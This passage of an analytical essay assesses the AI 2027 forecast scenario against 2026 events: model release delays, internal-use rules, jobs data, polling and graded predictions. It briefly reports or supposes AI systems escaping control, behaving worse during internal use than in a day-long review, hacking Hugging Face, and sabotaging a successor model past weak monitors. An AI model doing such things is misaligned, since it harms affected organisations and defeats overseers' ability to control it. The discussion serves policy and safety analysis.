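| September 2027 | 50 | 100 months | 51 months |

A company could truthfully say that its release schedule had not changed while the public went from less than three months of progress behind to more than four years. But the ordinary pace of research may be slowing, so the table probably exaggerates the difference a user would notice.

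OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back for much longer than two months. Its algorithmic progress runs at 3 times the ordinary rate in January and February, 4 times from March to May and 10 times in June. That adds up to 28 months of ordinary progress in half a year, during which its customers get no new model.

The public is also slow to notice because the models are best at AI research, which few people outside the industry ask them to do. Even a customer with the newest model might use it only for emails and spreadsheets and never see the ability that matters most to the plot.

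### Why OpenBrain keeps its models to itself

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 from the public for safety. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. But AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, and adds that OpenBrain wants to focus on its own research anyway. The model is still improving quickly with further training, so the company sees little reason to turn it into a product yet.

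OpenBrain also holds models back to keep its progress secret. Safety researchers had worried for years about AI that could automate AI research, chiefly because a company could use it internally and make progress too fast for people to follow. They saw this danger as a reason for more scrutiny, but OpenBrain cites it as a reason not to inform the public. Secrecy also delays the public reaction to job losses.

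Serving customers would also take chips away from research. In March 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3. If a million customers each kept one copy busy at the same speed, they would take up about 30% of its compute, more than the company uses for experiments in June. Serving them with Agent-3-mini would take only about 3%, and the AI Futures Project says OpenBrain designed it to need little compute so that it wouldn't slow internal work.

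### How long the public waited for Mythos

The nearest real case began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced the model in April but restricted it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It had strong grounds to fear misuse because, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in about a month of tests. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Developers had not yet fixed 99% of the vulnerabilities, so an attacker with the same model might have found flaws that could still be exploited.

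Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale on 9 June. Anthropic's staff had begun using one 105 days earlier. In a delay of that length, a company would make seven months of ordinary algorithmic progress with a multiplier of 2, and more than seven years of it with OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25.

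Anthropic (2026) describes the public model, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and when a customer asks for help with cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answers instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenBrain's customers get Agent-3-mini, a smaller model, whereas Anthropic's customers got the same model as its partners with some subjects blocked, so they were barely behind for most kinds of work.

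A delay of 105 days isn't unusual by the story's standards, since the AI Futures Project notes that companies often release a model a few months after getting internal results. The larger difference is that Anthropic told people about Mythos Preview, publishing a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and faults, two months before the general release. Outsiders in April 2026 could find out roughly what the model could do, even though they couldn't use it. In the scenario, outsiders can't find this out about Agent-2.

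The system card also has a section on assessing the model's alignment before internal deployment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says this new review lasted 24 hours. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. It was hard to test in advance for what the model might do on long tasks with network access. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so staff had been using models that behaved worse than the one Anthropic eventually described as finished. The review went beyond what the law required, but a day is very little time to find a fault that appears only in longer use.

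### What changed in late 2026

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to debate whether to release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people favoured keeping future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. "Far more powerful" is the judgment of anonymous insiders, not a measurement, but it fits what Anthropic has done since.

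In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models. The company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. In the same announcement, the company separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the training delay, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

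A pause in releases widens the gap between secret and public models if the company keeps improving its internal models. Delaying internal use or training slows the company's own progress, which tends to keep the gap from growing. Anthropic did all three, so its pause is less like OpenBrain's than it first appears. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from customers but uses it as heavily as possible itself.

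Outsiders also know much more about the secret models than they do in the story, partly because the companies publish what the models achieve. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders also learn about harm the models do. Unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, so an AI can harm a company that has no way to buy or test it.

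### Won't competition force companies to release?

AI companies need customers' money to pay for chips, and a company that withholds its best model may lose those customers to a competitor. AI 2027 accepts some of this, since OpenBrain releases both Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini in response to competitors. But OpenBrain has a comfortable lead, and in a close race, which the authors now expect, a company should lose more by withholding a model.

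In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that this pressure will weaken. A release slows down research because it takes a lot of tedious work on safeguards, legal checks, cloud partners and skills that customers want but researchers don't, such as designing slides. As models start to replace white-collar workers, each release may also provoke voters and governments. A company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model for a few more months. On this view, the delay will lengthen, and each month of it will also hide more progress.

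OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports the idea that a company benefits from using a model privately before releasing it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity rose so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, and OpenAI still released the model.

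Investors may not object to a delay as much as the revenue argument assumes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause, which came less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Many things can move a share price in a day, though, and investors might react very differently to a pause of a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also acknowledges a tension in this strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field.

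Events for most of 2026 fit the expectation of quick releases. Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use, but it was selling a model of the same class within about two months of the announcement. OpenAI gave up what Sottiaux considered its biggest advantage. The events of November are better evidence for AI 2027, though it is too early to tell whether the pause will last weeks or become normal. Nothing so far supports the story's assumption that a company could hide the existence of such models from the public for months.

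### Rules on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the loophole that leaves London uninformed. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of these assessments. But they have to publish a report on a particular model only when they make it available to outsiders. Under this law, California's officials might have learned about the risks of Agent-2, while voters would have read only OpenBrain's general policy. New York modelled much of its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on the Californian law.

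Amodei proposes going further by requiring companies to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or use it internally, and by letting the government block either step. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's, so a few people outside the company can see models before the public does.

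Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. Both analyses rest on the same model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

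Patel would add a release requirement to Amodei's waiting period, which doesn't require a company to release anything while it waits. Under his proposal, no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model shouldn't trust the model to create a more powerful one. He compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

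The comparison works for a model that might pursue goals of its own, but less well for misuse. Vetted employees are much less likely than the general public to ask for a biological weapon, so a model with weak misuse filters could be fairly safe to use internally even if it would be dangerous to sell. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a model helping a terrorist couldn't be trusted to catch one sabotaging its successor. That is a good reason to fix the monitors first, but a company eager to start on its next model would have a strong incentive to declare them fixed too early.

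Patel's rule would give outsiders three months to find faults that a short test could miss, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did. They would learn less about how fast AI research was accelerating. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once it had released Fable 5. He would also let companies make their public models refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't benefit. The public would then have a recent model, but not its ability to do AI research, which is what OpenBrain most wants to hide.

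## What happens to jobs, the economy and public opinion before superintelligence?

In AI 2027, everyday life has changed little by the time superintelligence arrives. In October 2027, two months earlier, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet US unemployment is only one percentage point higher than a year before. People dislike AI and fear for their jobs, and their anger leads the government to intervene, though without stopping OpenBrain.

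The AI Futures Project attached dates to its social predictions:

| Date in the story | Prediction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Share prices have risen 30% in 2026 | Due at the end of the year |
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Right about the direction |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Due by the end of the year |
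| July 2027 | Companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers | Not yet due |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain has a net approval of −35% | Not yet due |
| July 2027 | 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs of 2024 | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | Unemployment has risen one point in a year | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | Not yet due |

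The share price and protest predictions are weak tests of the scenario, even after their dates pass. Share prices depend on interest rates and many other things besides AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that make the best use of AI assistants lead the gains, so a 30% rise led by other companies would match the prediction without supporting the scenario's explanation for it. A crowd of 10,000 is also small for a protest in Washington.

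### Why does unemployment rise so little?

In May 2027, the President's advisers wonder whether AGI will cause an economic crisis, but they have some time because OpenBrain is withholding its best models. Until July, employers can buy only much weaker ones, so AI can transform OpenBrain's research long before it threatens most office jobs.

Organisations also take time to adopt the AI they can buy. In the story, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow down the Department of Defense's adoption of OpenBrain's models. Real companies have been slow too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey, with the share above 60% in computing and publishing. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than companies had predicted six months earlier. But the survey counts any use of AI, so a workplace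 where AI drafts a few emails counts as much as one where it does half the work.

In the scenario, some of the people AI replaces move into new jobs. In late 2026, AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches, but people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal. By July 2027, it is a better time than ever to be a consultant who helps businesses adopt AI.

A simple calculation shows how many people these new jobs would have to absorb. Suppose a tenth of American jobs in 2024 were remote and AI did a quarter of them, or 2.5% of all jobs that year. If one person lost work for each of those jobs, a one-point rise in the unemployment rate would mean that 40% of them were still looking, while the other 60% had found new work or given up looking. If a fifth of jobs were remote, the share who had found work or given up would be 80%.

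The 25% prediction is bolder than the unemployment prediction. By October, Agent-3-mini, the first public model better than a typical OpenBrain employee, has been on sale for only three months. Employers would have to give it a large share of their office work almost as soon as they could buy it, which seems unlikely given how slowly most of them have adopted AI so far.

The scenario's speed also limits the disruption. Only nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, and a large company might need that long to reorganise one department. At a fifth of that pace, which the authors considered plausible, the same AI progress would take almost four years, and much more of the job loss would come before superintelligence.

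### Is AI already taking jobs?

US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000, which economists call the wrong reason. People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 41 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed and one stops looking, the rate drops from 4.1% to 4.0% although nobody has found a job.

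The same problem could affect the story's prediction. A one-point rise from October 2026 would take unemployment to 5.1% in October 2027, but the rate might rise by less if AI took many jobs and discouraged people stopped looking for work. The American labour force shrank by a million in the year to November. Economists disagree about whether this is a bad sign. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job already have one and employers have few others to hire.

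Layoffs seem like a more direct measure. Lichtenberg reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count misses jobs that companies never advertise or don't refill when someone leaves. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

The monthly figures don't track AI's progress either. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, although AI had improved in the meantime. The firm's Andy Challenger suggests that a company may also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not the AI can do their work.

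Companies can also shed jobs by not hiring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its growth before the pandemic would predict, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers say companies never hired the missing workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

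It is hard to blame AI for the whole decline, which began only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when no AI could yet do much office work on its own. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic's hiring boom may also have contributed, and these better explain why the decline started. AI could still be responsible for more of the decline in 2026 than in 2023.

To separate AI from these other causes, researchers compare workers who are more and less exposed to it. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. Goldman likewise found that industries with more AI use had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. The relationship was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely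 explanation, but other differences between the industries could still explain it. For example, technology companies adopted AI early and also hired too many people during the pandemic.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, tried to remove some of these differences. Using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, they measured how pay and employment changed after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most. They then subtracted the change in the other occupations, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7%. The decline was much steeper for low earners, while top earners saw no significant effect. AI may therefore be holding down pay before it eliminates jobs. But the data end before the more capable agents of 2026, and an average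 for a whole occupation can hide what happens to its newest workers.

AI does seem to be reducing employment among young workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. This is compatible with Edlich and Slok's result. If this age group holds a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them lowers its total employment by less than 2%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss.

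Researchers still disagree about how much AI is to blame for young people's job troubles. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) finds that new research on graduates' degree subjects strengthens the case that AI is to blame, though the technology industry's hiring correction remains part of the explanation. A report covered in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) concludes that AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. Older workers are also affected. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that among people who have lost their jobs, those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

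AI 2027's prediction of "turmoil" for junior programmers looks right in its direction, since unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for the whole industry. But the prediction gives no number, so it would be hard to prove wrong, and the evidence doesn't yet show that AI caused most of the trouble.

AI's effect on employment would have to be much larger for AI alone to make the scenario's unemployment prediction come true. In June 2026, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. America's labour force is roughly 170 million, so a one-point rise in unemployment over a year would put about 1.7 million more people out of work, or 140,000 a month. That is about thirteen times Goldman's estimate. The effect may well be growing. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026)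 reports that Goldman's analysts thought in August that the damage was "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October they also saw it in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

AI has also created jobs, as the story predicted, but many of them are in construction and end when the buildings are finished. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's normal trend since 2022 would imply. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1% of GDP. Lichtenberg argues that, for now, AI looks more like a boom in capital spending than a revolution in productivity. The story includes both, with most of the productivity gains inside OpenBrain.

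### Do people dislike AI as much as in the story?

In July 2027, 25% of Americans in the story approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, a net approval of −35%. By August, net approval has fallen to nearly −40%. Many people see AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs.

Polls in 2026 already show a similar mood. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These worries cross party lines, according to the Associated Press' own report on the poll (2026). The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose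 AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

These polls make the story's hostile public easy to believe, but none of them measures approval of an AI company. Someone might think AI is moving too fast and still approve of a company that promises to be careful, or might oppose a data centre because of the noise.

It is less clear that people will care more about AI than about other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the November 2026 elections. In the scenario, 20% of people name AI as the country's most important problem, but only after a newspaper reports that a secret AI may be out of control. Polls taken before any such scandal can't show how large the reaction would be.

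Most people in the story dislike the company that makes the AI, but one in ten Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. People aged 15 to 22 make up only about a tenth of the population, so even if a third of them felt that way, they would account for 3% or 4% of Americans. Many people over 22 would have to feel the same for the prediction to come true.

### What does public opinion change in the plot?

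Before October 2027, public opinion affects what the White House offers voters much more than what it lets OpenBrain do. By August, officials know that AI is deeply unpopular, but they believe America will lose catastrophically to China if it stops developing AI. They offer job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and concentrate on winning the race.

The leaked memo about Agent-4 gives an already suspicious public a specific concern. Many members of Congress, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority. Some care most about jobs, others about misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help spread the anger. European leaders accuse America of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

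This backlash leads to both the subpoenas and the Oversight Committee, and the committee also helps the government calm the public. Agent-4 is still running when the White House announces that OpenBrain had been out of control but now has the oversight it needed.

Ten people decide what happens next. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps produce their 6–4 vote against Agent-4. In the race ending, that pressure isn't enough, and the public has little influence afterwards. By November most Americans support negotiating with China, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to carry on. He faces no national election until November 2028, long after Agent-5 has become a trusted adviser to much of the government.

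### Does the story underrate politics and ordinary people?

Ordinary people do very little in the months before the vote. They answer polls, read the news and hold some protests against AI, but there is no general strike and no town blocks a data centre. State governments barely appear. The only protest that clearly changes a decision comes from OpenBrain's own employees, who stop the White House from replacing their chief executive. A critic could reasonably say that AI 2027 imagines companies and governments in detail but gives everyone else little to do except watch.

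The AI Futures Project answers part of this objection in a side note on why Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain. The project says they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". That leaves the executive branch as almost the only body that can stop the company, so OpenBrain works hard to stay on good terms with it. A friendly White House can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down OpenBrain's competitors.

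This is a good answer if events move as fast as they do in the story. Only two months separate the leak from superintelligence, and Congress could hardly hold hearings, write a law and defend it in court in that time. Local opposition would have limited effect too, because a company refused by one town may build its data centre in another, and OpenBrain makes most of its progress in 2027 by improving algorithms on chips it already has.

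The claim that Congress would be uninformed is weaker. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have told the public a good deal about their unreleased models, and California already requires large developers to report on the risks of using models internally. A Congress that knew about Agent-2 in January 2027 would have had most of a year to act before the memo leaked, though it might still have done nothing.

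The answer is also weaker if AI improves more slowly. At a fifth of the story's pace, the events of January to October 2027 would last until late 2030, a period that includes a presidential election. Voters would have time to lose jobs, blame AI and choose candidates who promised to restrain it. A president might then have more to fear from voters than from falling behind China, if voters had come to care about AI as much as they cared about the economy and healthcare in October 2026.

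## How well have the predictions for 2025 and 2026 held up?

The faster AI improves, the less time voters and governments would have, and AI 2027 made enough dated predictions to check its pace against real progress. Until the spring of 2026, AI mostly improved more slowly than the scenario predicted. By that autumn, research at one leading company seemed to be speeding up earlier than predicted, and the authors moved their forecasts back towards 2027.

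Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first full grading of the predictions in February 2026. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In July they added a note raising the figure to about 75%.

### What a pace of 65% means

Measuring pace against AI 2027 puts test scores, dollars and chips on one scale. A pace of 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. If a test score reaches some level six months after publication in the scenario, and real models take ten months, the pace is 6/10, or 0.6.

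The overall score depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace, so a plain average gives compute almost half the weight. If, for example, the seven compute predictions ran at 0.9 of the predicted pace and the other eight, in four categories of two, ran at 0.6, the plain average would be 0.74. Averaging each category first, then averaging the five results, would give 0.66.

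The real figures differ in the same way. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the less flattering category figure because they are mainly unsure how capable a given amount of compute will make a model, and test scores measure that more directly.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Reality | Result |
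|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025 | 72.6% by the end of 2025 | Late |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| Largest training run | 50 times GPT-4 in 2025 | Probably not much larger than GPT-4.5 | Possibly behind |
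| AI's speed-up of AI research | 50% by early 2026 | Much less, by the authors' estimate | Behind |

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in Python software. When the best score was 72%, AI 2027 predicted that it would rise by 13 percentage points within months. It rose by 2.5.

Whether coding time horizons have kept pace with the predictions depends on which curve they are compared with. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 timelines model that ends in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors first published and later corrected. METR's newer measurements, in *METR Time Horizons*, show a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, shorter than the 4.5 months Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed.

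The score for research speed-up, a pace of 17%, needs the most care to interpret. The blog Second Thoughts first said it meant that the speed-up itself was 17% of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained in the comments that they had mainly revised their estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, suppose they had believed that AI was making research 20% faster in April 2025 and would make it 50% faster by early 2026, but later decided that the true figures were 5% and 25%. Measured from the old starting point, the speed-up has grown by 5 points instead of 30, a pace of 17%. Measured from the new one, it has grown by 20 points, a pace of 67%. AI would then be speeding up research much less than the scenario predicted, but the speed-up would be growing at two thirds of the predicted rate.

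Some of the qualitative predictions held up. AI agents arrived in 2025 but struggled to find wide use, and coding agents took on longer pieces of work. The authors found that people used agents through workplace chat programs less than the scenario had described. They also estimated the leading American company's lead at zero to two months, rather than the scenario's three to nine. The scenario predicted no further incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but that July xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors count this as only a possible counterexample because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

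### What the pace implies for the dates

In AI 2027, published in April 2025, the takeoff starts in January 2027 and ends in December 2027, 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start about 32 months after publication (21/0.65) and end after about 49 months (32/0.65).

| Pace | Start of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
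| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

Even the slowest row gives a date sooner than many experts expected in 2025. That date is also close to what the authors expected, since Alexander had already described the story on Astral Codex Ten as a fast scenario. A pace somewhat below 1 therefore does not count against them.

The calculation assumes that the whole timeline stretches by the same factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this in February, because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It is just as possible that the takeoff would come sooner than calculated. In the scenario, AI contributes little to research in the first year and most of the progress in the last, so the pace of 2025 is weak evidence about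 2027. How much AI speeds up research matters far more for the later dates than SWE-bench scores do.

### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its predicted pace. This time they left out the mid-2025 predictions of test scores, including the missed one for SWE-bench. They also left out the compute predictions for late 2025, many of which had been on pace. Some of the improvement since February may come from these changes.

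AI 2027 predicted scores for early 2026 on three tests that bear on AI research and hacking: OSWorld, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of problems from professional hacking competitions, and METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the starting code, 1 matches a solution by human experts, and the maximum is probably about 1.8. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025 and the median forecast of 421 people surveyed a year earlier.

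| Test | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Survey's forecast for end of 2025 | AI 2027's forecast for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 60% | 80% |
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 62% | 85% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

On all three tests, the score at the end of 2025 fell between the survey's forecast for that date and AI 2027's forecast for a few months later. If scores had kept rising at the 2025 rate, OSWorld would have reached 80% around the end of February 2026 and RE-Bench 1.3 around the end of April. But scores often rise more slowly near the top of a test, and nobody seems to have published a RE-Bench score of 1.3. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models of the time might have done better. The forecasts for early 2026 were therefore a little too fast at worst.

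AI 2027 was too cautious about revenue. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion during 2026 and ends the year at an annualised $55 billion, meaning its latest monthly revenue times twelve. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July, so at least one of them was earning at a rate of $50 billion or more with five months of the year left. Even without further growth, that company would take in $25 billion in the second half of the year. In the spring, Lifland put valuations close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives OpenBrain for April, although he was relying on private share trading and OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion.

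Revenue is better evidence than a test score, because customers pay for work they find useful. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to do research, because a company can earn a great deal from AI that writes ordinary business software but can't choose a good experiment.

The power use that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain for the end of 2026 looks high for a single company. In the scenario, OpenBrain's data centres draw 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 6 gigawatts a year later. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* that the largest operating site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. OpenBrain would need more than six such sites. The comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenBrain has many campuses and real companies also rent capacity from others.

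**Hacking and security.** AI became good at hacking earlier than the story predicted. In the story, Agent-2 nearly matches the best human hackers in early 2027, but Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities by April 2026. AI companies' defences, however, are behind the story. OpenBrain reaches the third security level set out by RAND, a research organisation, in 2026, which means it is safe from criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues judged in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though their protection of model weights may be better. By that judgement, AI 2027 was wrong about security, but weaker defences make the theft of a model more plausible.

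AI 2027 was right about China's technical position but wrong about its politics. The AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, and one index of capabilities puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the story. In the story, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but it has not merged them. China also has no data centre like the huge one the story places at Tianwan. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

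AI 2027's largest error, by its authors' own measure, was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. Like Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, it was more accurate about technology than about how people and governments would respond.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

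Neither figure is a progress multiplier, because neither compares Anthropic's progress with what it would be without AI. The first measures only who writes the code. Code output can grow 45-fold while research speeds up only a little if engineers request more code because it now takes less effort, or if they still wait for the same experiments. The second comes closer because it covers research as well as coding. If people would otherwise have spent 26% of their working time on the tasks Claude leads, and now spend none, they could do 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as much of everything else. But people might not have done some of those tasks without Claude, they still supervise the work, and a shortage of chips would reduce the gain. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

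Staff surveys suggest larger effects. Anthropic's employees reported working 1.25 times as fast with Claude in September 2025 and 4 times as fast with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is the median answer from only the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having an outsider question employees who understand exactly which kind of speed-up they are estimating.

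In August, Kokotajlo used such evidence to make a forecast. He guessed that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to full automation. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

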